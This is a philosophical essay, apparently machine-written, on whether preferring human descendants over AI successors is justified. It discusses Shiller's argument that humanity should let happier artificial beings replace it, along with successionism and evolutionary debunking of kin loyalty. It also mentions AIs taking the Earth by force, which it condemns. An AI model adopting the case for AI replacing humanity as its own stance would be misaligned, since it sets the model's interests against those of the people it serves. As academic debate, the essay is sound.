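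Suppose people score 0 on some scale, such as how cheerful their writing is. Each new model learns a share h of its habits from people and the rest from the previous model, and training adds one point of cheerfulness each time. The models' distance from people then settles at 1/h points, which is 2 points if half of each model's habits come from people and 10 if only a tenth do. If none do, the distance grows by a point with every new model.

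Real drift may be smaller or change direction, and developers can correct it if they notice it. They can also keep training models on human writing, which researchers have hoped would limit drift. Yakura and colleagues warn that human writing may itself be changing, since people have started to copy the models.

If people also move 5 percent of the way towards the current model each time a new one appears, and a tenth of each model's habits still come from people, the gap settles at about 6.7 points instead of 10. But people also become more cheerful by a third of a point with each new model, for as long as this continues. Models would then resemble the people around them more closely than if nobody had copied them, so a researcher who found the two alike couldn't assume that the models had inherited the likeness from people.

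## Whether loyalty to one's own kind is justified

Even if AI systems came to share most of what we value in ourselves, many people would still want human children to inherit the Earth. They might call this loyalty, while their critics call it prejudice.

### The quarrel at the party

At his 44th birthday party in July 2015, Elon Musk argued with Larry Page, then the chief executive of Google, about what advanced AI would do to humanity. Metz, Weise and colleagues report in *Ego, fear and money* (2023) that Page predicted humans would eventually merge with machines, and that many kinds of intelligence would one day compete for resources and the best would win. Musk replied that the machines would destroy humanity. Page called him a "specieist", someone who favours humans over the digital life of the future.

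Musk told the story again in April 2026, when he testified in his lawsuit against OpenAI, the AI company he had co-founded. He said that he had asked Page what would happen if AI wiped out all humans, and that Page had answered that this would be fine as long as AI survived (The Indian Express, *Elon Musk says OpenAI abandoned ‘charity’ mission*). Musk also told the court that OpenAI exists because of Page's insult (Roytburg, 2026, *Elon Musk accuses Google co-founder of loving robots as much as people*).

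The accounts differ on details. Walter Isaacson's biography of Musk describes a quarrel with Page about AI at a birthday party in 2013, as Thier notes in *How Elon Musk lost a friend over AI* (2023). Metz and colleagues spoke to two guests from the 2015 party, so the argument there probably happened much as reported. The remark about everyone dying comes from Musk, who was trying to win a lawsuit. He lost it in May, as Tabios reports in *Jury rejects Elon Musk’s lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026), but the case concerned OpenAI's change of mission, not what Page had said.

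Page's reported remarks express different views. Someone who cares about descent might accept humans merging with machines, since there could still be human descendants. The claim that the best intelligence would win is a prediction, and winning wouldn't show that the winner deserved to win. Rats have driven many island birds extinct without being better than the birds in any way we care about. But if Page did say that human extinction would be fine as long as AI survived, he was making a moral claim that others share. Slashdot's *AI's 'Cheerful Apocalyptics'* quotes a Wall Street Journal essay about technologists who think biological consciousness is worth no more than the digital kind.

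### The case for impartiality

The psychologist Richard Ryder coined the word "speciesism" in 1970, and the philosopher Peter Singer made it famous in his 1975 book *Animal Liberation*. Singer argued that any being's suffering matters as much as the equal suffering of any other being. Racists violate this principle by giving more weight to the interests of their own race, and someone who ignores a pig's pain because it is a pig violates it in the same way. If we condemn the racist, we should condemn the speciesist too, unless we can find a relevant difference.

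Singer was writing about animals, but his principle applies equally to any AI that can suffer. It doesn't require us to create such an AI or make room for it, just as believing that all children matter equally doesn't require a couple to have a third.

The philosopher Derek Shiller supplies the missing step. Shiller, in *In Defense of Artificial Replacement*, argues from roughly these premises.

1. We will be able to make artificial minds that resemble ours in every morally relevant way, including consciousness.
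2. It will be fairly easy to leave out our worst traits, such as cruelty and physical decline.
3. If a fairly small sacrifice on our part would make future generations much better off, we should make it, even if different beings would then exist.
4. Resources are limited, and artificial creatures could use them to live much better lives than humans do.

Shiller concludes that once such creatures are possible, we should let humanity die out and devote our resources to them. He would not have anyone killed or coerced. Each generation could be smaller than the last, and the final humans would have their artificial successors for company. He claims that replacing ourselves would be "the good and decent thing" to do, but not that having human children would be wrong.

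Shiller defends the third premise with an example about climate change. Suppose one generation can live slightly better by burning more fuel, but lives a century later will be much worse as a result. The decision also affects who meets whom, so the people born into the hotter world would not otherwise have existed, and none of them is worse off than they would have been. Most of us still think the decision is wrong, so we must be objecting to the lower level of well-being, whoever experiences it. He argues that if this is a reason not to choose a lower level, it is equally a reason to choose a higher one.

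The condition that the loss to us be comparatively low gives us little protection, because any loss meets it if the future is long enough. Suppose that ending the human line deprives the last generations of 100 units of well-being, and that the artificial population is better off than humans would have been by one unit a year. The gains equal the loss after a century and are 100 times as large after ten thousand years. The same reasoning would justify impoverishing everyone alive for the sake of slightly happier people in the distant future, which few of us would accept.

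Shiller also considers the objection that humans add to the world's diversity. He replies that artificial creatures could be more varied than we are, and that we could keep a small number of humans in communities of their own. A few thousand people in such communities would continue the unbroken line of parents and children, so humanity would continue under the descent criterion. But most people who dislike replacement would hardly be satisfied with this, because they want humans to shape their own future, which the survival of the line doesn't guarantee.

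A person can also want humanity to have a good successor without wanting humanity to be replaced. *AI Successors Worth Creating?* discusses a proposal by Andrea Lavazza and Murilo Vilaça to prepare AI successors as insurance, in case a pandemic or runaway climate change kills everyone. According to the commentary, such successors would probably not be worth much if they were not conscious, however well they played chess or the piano. If they were conscious, even someone fiercely loyal to humanity could support the plan, because preparing for human extinction does not mean agreeing to it.

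### What would be lost?

In *If Artificial Superintelligence Were to Cause Our Extinction*, Torres (2025) separates the process of going extinct from the state of being extinct. What Torres calls an equivalence view holds that extinction is bad only because of the suffering and early deaths in the process. On this view, nothing would be bad about extinction that resulted from everyone freely choosing to have no children. A further-loss view holds that the absence of humanity afterwards is bad as well. The philosopher Derek Parfit held such a view. He thought the difference between 99 percent of people dying and everyone dying was much greater than the difference between peace and 99 percent dying.

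Further-loss theorists disagree about what the loss would be. Torres lists a vast number of happy future lives, unfinished projects such as a complete science of the universe, and what may be the only moral agents ever to exist. But successful AI successors could supply all of these, since they could be happy, complete that science and act on moral reasons. Someone who objects even to good successors therefore has to name a loss that they could not make up for.

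In 2019 the psychologists Stefan Schubert, Lucius Caviola and Nadira Faber published a study of how people in Britain and the United States think about human extinction. Participants compared a world at peace, a catastrophe that kills 80 percent of people, and a catastrophe that kills everyone. Fewer than a quarter agreed with Parfit that going from 80 percent dead to everyone dead was a greater loss than going from peace to 80 percent dead. The proportion rose to nearly half when the catastrophe sterilised people instead of killing them, or when the victims were zebras. It reached about three-quarters when the researchers said that humanity would otherwise have a utopian future.

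Most people seem to have been thinking mainly about the deaths. When the researchers removed the deaths or described a wonderful future, more people noticed the loss of the future. But none of the scenarios included AI successors, so the answers can't show whether a utopia of happy machines would have consoled anyone. To test that, researchers would have to describe two equally happy futures without early deaths, one with human descendants and one with AI, and ask which was better. They would also need to ask whether participants believed the machines were happy, since doubt about that could be mistaken for loyalty to humans.

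### Williams's aliens

Bernard Williams defended a preference for humans in his 2006 essay *The Human Prejudice*. Finneron-Burns uses his distinction between cosmic and human importance in defining humanity. Williams thought it was no mistake to care more about humans than the universe does, because the universe doesn't care about anything. He also thought that the fact that a human being was in danger is a complete reason for a rescue. Racists, he thought, seldom treat race as a complete reason, and usually support their preference with false claims about the people they despise.

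Williams imagined aliens who are benevolent, fair-minded and much wiser than we are. After studying us carefully, they conclude that the world would be better if they removed us. Williams thought the only question left would then be which side you are on, and that a person who helped the aliens because their argument was good would be something like a collaborator. Singer replied that people ask the same question in wars between nations and ethnic groups, usually to suggest that anyone who hesitates is a traitor.

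In *Should The Future Be Human?* (2024), the blogger Scott Alexander describes a similar case, in which an alien fleet is on its way to kill everyone and take the Earth's resources. Alexander bets that even Page would side with the humans, and points out that nobody would call Native Americans racist for not wanting English colonists to wipe them out. He explains these judgments by appeal to rights rather than loyalty, since killing people and taking their land violates their rights to life, liberty and property. He would be most willing to accept replacement by AI if the AI didn't use force.

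Alexander's explanation seems right for his own case, since a visitor from a third planet with no loyalty to either side would also condemn the invasion. It explains much of Williams's case too, because removing people without their consent violates their rights even if the aliens mean well. To test loyalty alone, suppose the aliens show us, truthfully, that their children would live happier lives here than ours would. They ask us to stop having children and promise to leave if we refuse.

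Few of us would think we had to agree. But this doesn't show that loyalty is justified either, because people are entitled to decide for themselves whether to have children, as Shiller accepts. Loyalty matters more to what we should hope for and vote for. If a government could spend its budget on helping families raise children or on creating happier artificial people, would choosing the families be a bias?

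### A preference for one's own kind

Opponents of successionism, the view that it would be acceptable or good for AI to replace humanity, can say they prefer humans much as they prefer their own families, without claiming that flesh has special value. A father would not exchange his children for cleverer, kinder ones, even if the exchange made the world happier, and he doesn't expect strangers to love his children as he does.

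Someone with this preference can accept a lot of change. They may accept humans slowly becoming something else, if each generation comes from the one before and approves of the next. They may even accept descendants who live in a computer simulation, as long as it works faultlessly and everyone in it has a full life. But they may hesitate if a woman proposes to edit her own genes, one at a time, until she is what her remote descendant would have been. The result might be the same, but the children in between would never have lived, and those children matter for their own sake, not only as steps towards a later generation.

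This preference is less biological than it seems. Simulated descendants would count, despite having no cells or DNA, because parents in the simulation had raised them. The person seems to want family life to continue, with biological descent as its usual form.

The comparison with a father is also imperfect because his children already exist, and replacing them would mean killing them or sending them away. In Shiller's proposal, artificial children would replace human children who have not been born, and a couple who decide not to have a child do not betray one. Humans who are never born can't complain of being left out, which is the same point that opponents of successionism sometimes make about AIs we never build. Loyalty to future humans must therefore be based on the wishes of people alive now, or on their ties to humanity as a whole.

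Some critics also doubt that anyone understands human life well enough to improve on it by starting again. Suppose a developer offers to replace a wood with plastic trees that are greener and smell stronger. A woman who walks there every day may be unable to say exactly what she would miss, but she would be right to refuse. Defenders of successionism can reply that the plastic wood is worse than the original. If the developer instead brought back the ancient trees and the animals that loggers had driven out, she might be delighted. Her difficulty in describing what she values is a good reason to distrust a quick replacement, especially an irreversible one, but it doesn't show that every replacement would be worse.

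A bolder answer is that people may defend their place in the world without first proving that they deserve it. A family may do this in its own home. But the owners of an AI company could make the same claim for their project, and AIs could make it for themselves. If everyone may pursue their own side's interests without limit, the strongest will win, and humans may not be the strongest. The family is safe in its home because its neighbours recognise a right that belongs to every household, even those they don't care about. Loyalty to humans would also need the protection of rules that favour no one.

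### Is common descent the right kind of relationship?

In an influential 1997 article on partiality, *Relationships and Responsibilities*, the philosopher Samuel Scheffler argued that to value a relationship for its own sake is partly to see it as a source of reasons. If Leila sees no more reason to visit her friend Tom in hospital than to visit a stranger, she doesn't value their friendship. Similarly, people who value their connection with humanity will think it gives them reasons to protect humanity. But a gangster may value his gang just as sincerely, so we also need to know which relationships are worth valuing.

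In *Which Relationships Justify Partiality?* (2010), Niko Kolodny argues, roughly, that a relationship is a history of encounters, and that it gives us reasons resembling those the encounters themselves give us. If a neighbour helps you once, you have some reason to be grateful. If you and she help each other for thirty years, you have a similar but much stronger reason to be loyal. People who merely share a blood type have no such history, so on this view they have no such reason to be loyal to each other.

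Common descent looks more like sharing a blood type. Two strangers who discover they are fifth cousins share ancestors, but neither has done anything for the other. The tie between parent and child is different because somebody had to feed and protect the child. Everyone alive is here because someone looked after them, and someone looked after that person before. This chain of care runs through human history alongside the chain of births, and it is a much better candidate for a relationship that deserves loyalty.

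Either chain can continue without the other. When an infertile generation adopts babies from another planet, as in the case considered earlier, the chain of births ends but the chain of care continues. A man who donates sperm and never meets the child adds only to the chain of births. If care is the reason for loyalty, the adopted children have as good a claim to loyalty as anyone, and an AI could have one too if people had actually raised it and it could benefit from being raised.

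Scheffler later offered another reason to care about the future in *Why Worry About Future Generations?* (2018). Much of what we do makes sense only if others will come after us. An architect who learned that everyone would be gone in thirty years might lose interest in a building meant to last for centuries. This gives us a strong reason to want successors of some kind, but not necessarily human ones. AIs might admire her building and maintain it. But cancer research would lose its point if only AIs succeeded us, because they don't get cancer.

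### Would the same reasoning justify racial loyalty?

If common descent is a reason for loyalty, closer descent should be a stronger one. Two Icelanders usually have more recent ancestors in common than an Icelander and a Kenyan do, so they would have more reason to favour each other. Most people who invoke loyalty to humanity would find that conclusion repugnant. They could reply that only belonging to the human line counts, and that all humans belong to it equally. But then they have to explain why loyalty should be owed to the whole species and no further, when members of a family also share ancestors, and humans share ancestors with chimpanzees and oak trees.

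Williams's point about false beliefs doesn't remove the difficulty, because a racist might drop every false claim and say only that he prefers his own kind, just as others prefer humans. We would still object if he turned away tenants or patients on that basis, because they would be denied homes or treatment for no good reason.

We accept some kinds of group loyalty. If a people of a few thousand hope that their community will still exist in 500 years, and teach their children its language, we usually admire them. We start to worry if they forbid their children to marry outsiders, or refuse to accept an adopted child who has grown up among them. By analogy, humanity can want to continue as a group without being guilty of anything like racism. But the analogy doesn't support the descent criterion, because we object when such a community insists on ancestry.

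AIs differ from us far more than human groups differ from one another, and this may matter a great deal when comparing the exclusion of AIs with the exclusion of a human group. But this argument depends on what AIs are like, so it would apply equally to biological descendants who had changed as much.

### How far does partiality reach?

Parents usually care more about their children than about their great-great-grandchildren. The philosopher Andreas Mogensen has considered whether such partiality could justify giving less weight to the distant future, an idea he calls discounting for kinship. He thinks the idea has serious limitations as a rule for individuals, but that these mostly disappear when the global community decides as a whole.

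Suppose everyone who can be happy or suffer has a basic weight of 1, and kinship adds a bonus. The bonus is 9 for oneself and falls by a fifth with each generation, so a descendant n generations ahead has a weight of 1 + 9 × 0.8ⁿ. An AI with equally strong interests but no kinship with us has a weight of 1.

| Generations ahead | Weight of a descendant | Weight of an AI |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8.2 | 1 |
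| 5 | 3.9 | 1 |
| 10 | 2.0 | 1 |
| 20 | 1.1 | 1 |
| 33 | 1.01 | 1 |

The numbers are invented, but any bonus that keeps shrinking in this way eventually becomes negligible. After about a thousand years, kinship gives us almost no reason to prefer human descendants to AIs who would live equally well. This kind of partiality supports protecting our children from AI much more strongly than it supports a human civilisation a million years from now.

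Replacement by AI would have to happen in some particular generation, and the people of that generation would have living children. If AI threatened those children, their parents would have a very strong reason to resist. A long series of parents who each protect their own children can keep the human line going for a million years, even if none of them cares about descendants that distant. This argument applies to violent replacement and to any scheme that would leave children with a bleak future, but not to a generation that freely decides to have no children.

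Someone who objects to that would need a loyalty to humanity that doesn't fade with distance. Patriots often have a similar loyalty. They care whether their country will exist in 300 years without caring about any particular person who will live there. This attachment seems reasonable, but a country can survive while its people's ancestry changes completely, so it is again unclear that the attachment must be to a line of descent.

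### Three things loyalty might permit

A person loyal to humanity might refuse to be replaced, favour humans when their interests conflict with those of AIs, or deny that AIs matter morally at all. Page's insult does not distinguish between these positions, which need very different amounts of justification.

Refusing to be replaced is the form of loyalty that needs the least justification. Suppose a couple live in a house that another family would enjoy more. The couple can admit that the other family's happiness matters as much as their own and still decline to move out, since enjoying the house more doesn't by itself entitle anyone to it. In the same way, we can believe that a conscious AI's pain is as bad as ours and still plan for a human future. AIs that don't yet exist have no claim to be created. Those that exist may have a claim to go on living and to be treated decently, but it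 doesn't follow that we must die out to make room for them.

Favouring humans in conflicts is harder to justify, and whether it is justified depends on what is at stake. Imagine a power cut that leaves enough electricity for either a hospital ward with ten patients or a computer running ten conscious AIs, who will be lost for good if it stops. Choosing the patients seems defensible, much as a mother may save her own son from a fire before a stranger's. But if the electricity would only cool an office for ten people, letting the AIs die to keep those people comfortable would be gravely wrong. Parfit similarly argued that a government may give priority to its own citizens' welfare, but that this doesn't entitle it to inflict grave harm on foreigners.

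There could also be reasons to limit AIs' influence that have nothing to do with loyalty. If a company could copy a conscious AI a million times overnight, and every copy had a vote, the company could swing elections. A rule against this would favour humans in practice, but a fair-minded AI might support it too.

Loyalty can't justify denying that AIs matter. A mother's love for her son gives her a reason to help him first, but it doesn't make another boy's broken leg hurt any less. Likewise, whether an AI can suffer depends on the AI, not on our loyalties. We may conclude that present systems feel nothing, but that conclusion has to rest on evidence about those systems, and we should be especially careful about it if it saves us money.

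Page's "specieist" therefore fairly describes someone who would ignore an AI's suffering because it isn't human, but not someone who only wants humanity to continue. The latter could support laws against mistreating conscious AIs and also oppose creating them if we weren't prepared to share the world with them.

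## Whether evolution discredits the preference for kin

Most people find it obvious that they owe more to their own children than to strangers, and many find it nearly as obvious that human children should inherit the Earth. Evolutionary biologists can explain the first conviction, and perhaps part of the second, without assuming that either is correct. Some philosophers conclude from this that we should stop trusting such convictions.

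### Hamilton's rule

In 1964 the British biologist William Hamilton worked out when natural selection favours helping a relative at a cost to oneself. It does so when

rB > C,

where C is the number of children the helper loses by helping, B is the number the recipient gains, and r is how closely the two are related. In simple cases, r is the chance that a gene copy in the helper is also in the recipient because they share recent ancestry. It is 1/2 for a child or a full sister and 1/8 for a first cousin.

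Suppose a woman gives food to her sister in a famine, and as a result has 0.4 fewer children on average while her sister has one more. Sisters have a relatedness of 0.5, and 0.5 × 1 is greater than 0.4, so a gene variant that inclines women to do this will spread. If she gives the food to a cousin instead, the relatedness is only 0.125, and the variant will spread only if the cousin has more than 3.2 extra children. Selection can favor sisters in this way without the women knowing any of this, by making them fonder of sisters than of cousins.

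Relatedness to a direct descendant halves with each generation, so without inbreeding it is (1/2)^k for a descendant k generations on.

| Descendant | k | Relatedness | Children the descendant must gain for each one the helper loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Child | 1 | 0.5 | More than 2 |
| Great-grandchild | 3 | 0.125 | More than 8 |
| Descendant ten generations on | 10 | About 0.001 | More than 1,024 |

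These figures are averages, since many of a woman's descendants ten generations on carry none of her DNA.

She may have many descendants by then. If everyone in her line has two children, the tenth generation will have 1,024 people, and their relatedness to her will add up to one, the same total as for two children. In theory, selection could favour a sacrifice that helped them all. But for most of our history nobody could do much for people three centuries ahead, let alone help only their own descendants among them, so selection had little chance to give us strong feelings about them.

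### Why kin selection doesn't produce loyalty to a species

Any two people have almost identical DNA, which might suggest that Hamilton's rule favours loyalty to all humans. It doesn't, because biologists measure relatedness against the population average:

r = (recipient's share − average share) / (helper's share − average share).

A person's "share" is the fraction of their copies of a gene that are the helpful variant. Suppose the average share is 20 percent and a helper has two copies of the variant, which makes her share 100 percent. Her sister's expected share is 60 percent, because on average half of the sister's copies match the helper's by shared descent and the other half are like anyone else's. That gives r = (0.6 − 0.2) / (1 − 0.2) = 0.5. A stranger's expected share is 20 percent, so r is zero, and no benefit to the stranger is large enough to satisfy the rule.

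Helping everyone has the same result. Suppose that 100 people in a population of 1,000 have a variant that makes them work to protect the whole species. Their work raises everyone else's number of surviving children by 10 percent, but the effort limits their own increase to 9 percent. If everyone would otherwise have had one surviving child, the protectors have 109 and the rest have 990. The variant's share falls from 10 percent to 9.9 percent, although the whole species is better off. If the protectors' work prevented extinction, it would also save everyone without the variant.

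Kin selection can still favour loyalty to a small band whose members are more closely related than average. Some biologists also think that groups with loyal members outlasted other groups. But those groups' main rivals were usually other humans, so this would explain loyalty to a tribe better than loyalty to humanity.

Loyalty to the species probably has other sources, perhaps including people's readiness to form groups of any kind. In the early 1970s, the psychologist Henri Tajfel and his colleagues divided schoolboys into two groups, supposedly by which of two abstract painters they preferred. The boys then divided money between other, anonymous boys, and tended to give more to members of their own group. If a taste in painting can make people favor their own group, the difference between humans and machines surely can too.

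Culture is another likely source. Many religions teach that humans have a special place in creation, and human rights campaigners often speak of a "human family", a phrase that draws on people's feelings for their own relatives. Films about invading aliens and murderous robots encourage the whole audience to side with the humans.

### The debunking argument

Street (2006), in *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value*, lists judgements that people make in almost every culture, including that we have greater obligations to our own children than to complete strangers. She explains this judgement by kin selection, though she doesn't claim that anyone inherits the judgement itself. Our ancestors inherited simpler tendencies, such as feeling that a threat to their offspring called for a response. Once people could reason and speak, they turned many of these tendencies into principles.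 She suggests that if we had evolved like lions, a male might feel called on to kill another male's offspring, and our principles would be very different.

A debunking argument uses this kind of explanation and is meant to show that a belief is unjustified. In *Evolutionary Debunking Arguments*, Kahane (2011) gives its general form as two premises, one about what caused the belief and another that this cause does not track the truth. The argument about kin runs roughly as follows.

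1. We believe that we have more reason to help our kin than to help others with equal interests, because this seems obvious to us. It seems obvious because selection favoured ancestors who put their kin first.
2. Putting kin first helped those ancestors leave descendants whether or not the belief was true.
3. The fact that it seems obvious is therefore no evidence that it is true.
4. Unless something else supports the belief, we are not justified in holding it.

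The third step concerns probability. Suppose Priya thinks there is an even chance that people have more reason to help their kin. She then notices how strongly she feels that they do. If selection would have given 95 percent of people this feeling whether or not it was correct, noticing it multiplies her odds by 0.95/0.95, which is 1, so she should still think the chance is even. Kahane stresses that a debunking argument can remove the support for a belief but can't show that the belief is false.

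The second premise is open to challenge. The philosopher Derek Parfit thought selection might have favoured our ability to respond to real reasons, as it favoured speed in cheetahs, because this ability partly helped our ancestors survive. Street thinks a simpler explanation is better. Caring for your children leaves you with more surviving children, just as pulling your hand away from a hot pan protects you, and neither requires a judgement about what is good. Adding that it is *true* that you ought to care for your children doesn't help explain why the tendency spread.

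She also does not think that careful reflection would easily correct the distortion. She compares relying on evolved judgements to setting out for Bermuda and letting the wind and tides steer the boat. When we reflect on one value, we test it against our other values, which selection also shaped, so reflection is not the independent compass it seems to be.

De Lazari-Radek and Singer use the argument more selectively in *The objectivity of ethics and the unity of practical reason* (2012). They argue that selection can explain why we favour ourselves and our families, but not why anyone would come to believe in complete impartiality, the principle that one individual's good matters no more than another's "from the point of view of the universe". They conclude that the argument discredits partiality but not impartiality. If they are right, this removes one of the main obstacles to Shiller's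 case for letting happier artificial beings replace us.

Kin selection doesn't explain loyalty to the whole species, so debunking that loyalty requires a different first premise. In *Speciesism and Tribalism* (2021), Jaquet argues that we believe humans matter more than other animals largely because of tribalism, our tendency to favour our own group, and that this is no way to arrive at the truth. His earlier paper, *A debunking argument against speciesism* (2019), traces the belief to the discomfort of eating meat while thinking it wrong to harm animals unnecessarily. People can relieve that discomfort by deciding that animals matter much less than humans.

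Both explanations could apply to AI. Machines are an obvious out-group, and anyone who profits from the unpaid work of AI systems has a motive to believe that those systems don't matter. But Jaquet challenges the belief that human interests count for more, and someone can want humanity to continue without believing that.

Culture may also be a more respectable source than tribalism. People learn arguments from one another as well as prejudices. The belief that women should vote spread through culture, partly because its supporters had good arguments. To debunk a learned loyalty, a critic has to show that good reasons played no important part in its spread.

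### How much would the argument debunk?

The debunking argument is difficult to use against partiality alone. Kahane (2014), in *Evolution and Impartiality*, points out that a rule to weigh everyone's good equally is empty until we say what is good for anyone. De Lazari-Radek and Singer therefore need the belief that suffering is bad, and evolution explains that belief even more easily than it explains favouritism towards kin. Street gives the example of a creature that enjoyed the feeling of its bones breaking, which would leave few descendants.

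So either the debunking argument works against both beliefs or it works against neither. If it works against both, we should treat everyone's good equally but have no idea what their good consists of. De Lazari-Radek and Singer reply that if an evolutionary explanation undermines every theory of well-being, it gives us no reason to prefer one theory to another, and we can go back to comparing them on other grounds. Kahane compares this to a cult whose members disagree about why their leader is great. If they discover that they believe in his greatness only because someone brainwashed them, they shouldn't go back to arguing about why he is great.

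Each way of defending the belief that suffering is bad seems to defend partiality toward kin too. If we can confirm by reasoning that pain is bad, whatever evolution made us feel, many people would say we can also confirm that parents should put their children first. If we may instead assume that pain is bad, because we can't defend our beliefs about anything, even what we see, without assuming some of them, then parents may start from their own firm convictions as well.

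The two may still differ in an important way, since someone with a burnt hand seems to learn that pain is bad by feeling it, and nothing comparable happens when he thinks about his duties to a nephew. Kahane replies that being aware of a pain and what it is like is not the same as being aware that it is bad. That seems too strict, since it is hard to describe what a bad burn is like without mentioning that one wants it to stop. But even if this difference saves someone's belief that his own pain is bad for him, it doesn't show that he should care equally about everyone else's.

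Impartial concern for others may itself be an extension of concern for kin. Kahane imagines a man who spends all his time counting the blades of grass in his garden. A critic tells him that his garden isn't special, so he should count all the grass in the world. But if counting grass is pointless, counting more of it is no improvement. Similarly, if our evolved concern for relatives has no basis, we can't give it one by extending it to everyone.

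Crisp (2025), in an article with the same title as de Lazari-Radek and Singer's, raises a further difficulty. Selection in social animals should favour creatures that care most about themselves and their relatives but also cooperate with others. It would produce neither complete impartiality nor complete selfishness. If a principle gains credibility because evolution can't explain it, the principle that we have reason to promote only our own good gains as much as universal benevolence does. Crisp also notes that an evolutionary explanation doesn't always discredit a belief. Arithmetic was useful to our ancestors, but that doesn't make us doubt that 7 + 5 = 12.

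The truth of arithmetic helps explain why the ability to do it was useful. A woman who sees seven wolves go into a wood and five more follow is safer if she believes there are twelve, because there are twelve. Nobody has given a comparable explanation of why putting kin first would be useful only if it were right.

### Love for one's own children

A mother's love for her son presumably has an evolutionary origin too, and hardly anyone thinks she is mistaken to love him. If an evolutionary origin doesn't discredit her love, it shouldn't by itself discredit loyalty to humanity.

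Love can't be false, because it isn't a belief, but it comes with beliefs. For instance, the mother thinks she ought to collect her own son from school before she helps with anyone else's. She can defend this without appealing to how obvious it feels. Children do better when particular adults put them first, so even an impartial observer would want most parents to be partial. She has also looked after him for years, and he relies on her.

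Neither defence depends on descent, since both would apply equally if her son were adopted. We can therefore justify much parental partiality without relying on the evolved intuition, but only as loyalty to the people we care for.

Parents' evolved love for their children may not be about genetic descent. Parents cannot detect DNA, and selection gave them affection for the babies they bore or brought up because those babies were usually their genetic offspring. A couple who unknowingly take the wrong baby home from hospital will love him as their son. Their love doesn't fit the theory that parental love is for a genetic descendant. Some people do want a genetic tie for its own sake, and that wish is more open to evolutionary debunking than parental love is, at least if they claim that everyone has reason to share it.

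### A preference that claims no truth

People who prefer humans the way they prefer their own families, without expecting strangers to agree, can reply that they never claimed to have found a truth about value. A man who supports his home town's football club will hardly be troubled to learn that he does so because he was born nearby, since he never thought its victories were objectively better than any other club's.

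Kahane agrees that debunking arguments don't undermine this position. The claim that evolution failed to track the truth about value matters only if there is a truth about value independent of what we care about. Williams denied that such a truth exists, so in Kahane's view he had no reason to be troubled by the claim.

Street accepts the same solution for values in general. She thinks things are valuable because creatures value them, and she uses pain to support the idea. Some patients report that after taking certain drugs they feel the same sensation as before but no longer mind it. If they came to enjoy it, she argues, it would be implausible to say that the sensation still gave them a reason to get rid of it. On her view, pain is bad at least partly because of the sufferer's own reaction to it. A parent's love can give the parent reasons in much the same way.

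On this account, people can still be wrong about their own values. Street's example is a man who thinks he may treat members of some other group worse. He is mistaken if he would give up this judgement after comparing it carefully with everything else he values. Someone who prefers humans could be mistaken in the same way. She may believe that accidents of birth shouldn't decide how much anyone's suffering counts, and then find that she has been ignoring the suffering of AIs because they weren't born human. If she still has the preference after the comparison, she can keep it, even knowing that it came from evolution.

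If she defends the preference this way, as only her own, she can't tell Larry Page that he is mistaken to lack it. She can oppose him, outvote him and try to change his mind, but he can reply that he is equally entitled to his preference for digital minds. The defence also offers AIs little protection. On Street's account, an AI that hates its pain has a reason to end it, but whether we have a reason to help depends on what we would care about after reflection.

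### The same argument against successionism

Supporters of AI successors also appeal to evolution. Hanson calls hostility towards our AI descendants an evolutionary mistake, because selection favours creatures that support their descendants. But if the fact that selection favoured loyalty to kin is no evidence that such loyalty is right, the same goes for indulging descendants. Hanson explains people's fear of AI as an evolved wariness of rivals, which amounts to a debunking argument, but he then appeals to our indulgence towards descendants, which by his own account also evolved.

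Hamilton's rule doesn't support Hanson either. An AI carries none of our DNA, so its genetic relatedness to us is zero. Hanson could answer that he counts culture as part of our inheritance. But relatedness is measured against an average, and a model trained on millions of people's writing may resemble the average writer more than any particular one. Its cultural relatedness to most of us would then also be close to zero. It would be highest for the few people whose views developers deliberately build into the model, and could be negative for people whose communities have written very little.

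Jan Kulveit, an AI researcher, offers a debunking explanation of successionism as a whole. In *The Memetics of AI Successionism* he argues that the view would spread whether or not it was true, because it relieves a tension. Most people who build advanced AI know the arguments that it could end in disaster, and they also want to think of themselves as good. They may dread extinction, feel sad that machines will outdo them, want to be on the winning side, and believe from long experience that technology makes life better. If they see AI's replacement of humanity as a noble achievement, they can continue their work and still think of themselves as good.

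Kulveit thinks successionists assemble this view from ideas that are already popular. Some dwell on human cruelty, so that losing humanity seems less sad. Others compare a preference for humans to racism, call AIs our children, or say that history is moving in this direction anyway. He considers successionism false and dangerous, but his account of how it spreads doesn't depend on either claim.

The account is plausible but untested. It implies that successionist views should be most common among people who work on AI or know people who do. But a survey could also find this pattern because people who admire machines are more likely to take jobs building them. Kulveit also acknowledges that successionism is one of the less common ways to relieve the tension. Many developers instead tell themselves that the risk is small, or that it is better for responsible people to build AI first.

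A reader of the post objected that someone could write nearly the same analysis of the AI safety movement. In what appears to be his reply, Kulveit admits similar concerns about how ideas about AI doom spread. Loyalty to humanity is just as easy to explain this way, since everyone who hears that humans are special is human and is flattered by the idea. Kulveit describes AI developers relieving their discomfort by deciding that humans matter less than AIs. Jaquet's earlier paper uses the same mechanism to explain a preference for humans, with meat-eaters relieving their discomfort by deciding that animals matter less.

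None of this answers an actual argument for replacement. Kahane mentions a theory that Karl Marx wrote about alienation because he had a painful skin disease that is said to cause self-loathing. Even if the theory is correct, we have to judge what Marx wrote by the reasons he gave. We should judge Shiller's argument the same way, however comforting some AI developers may find it. Debunking is more relevant when a premise rests on intuition alone. Shiller supports his premise about sacrifice with an intuition about climate change, so one could ask where that intuition came from, and also where we got the intuition that human descendants are worth more to us than equally happy strangers.

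### What remains if we discount both sides' intuitions?

If we set aside every intuition that evolution or social pressure could explain, we would have to give up loyalty to humanity, but also the belief that happy lives are better than miserable ones, which Shiller's case for replacement depends on. We would then have no reason to preserve humanity or to replace it, so neither side can use such a general argument against the other.

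We could instead set aside only the intuitions in dispute. The loyalist stops assuming that descendants matter more just because they are ours, and the successionist stops assuming that cleverer or fitter beings ought to inherit the Earth. Both still believe that suffering is bad, that killing people is wrong, and that people's wishes about their own lives count. Evolution can probably explain these beliefs too, so we would be keeping them only because both sides accept them.

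The shared beliefs imply that AIs must not take the Earth by force, that we shouldn't mistreat any AIs that can suffer, and that a world of machines that feel nothing would be a terrible successor to ours. Most people alive now want children or hope that other people will have them, and their wishes count in favour of a human future. But if most people came to want AI successors, their wishes would count the other way, so this argument doesn't show that descent matters in itself.

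Crisp suggests that some of what remains is more secure than the rest. He imagines visiting two planets. The inhabitants of the first will throw away something valuable for no reason, while those of the second give their own good no extra weight for being their own. He doubts the first group's rationality more than the second's. By analogy, a species that gave its own kind no extra weight would be unusual but not irrational, whereas refusing a better future for no reason would be irrational.

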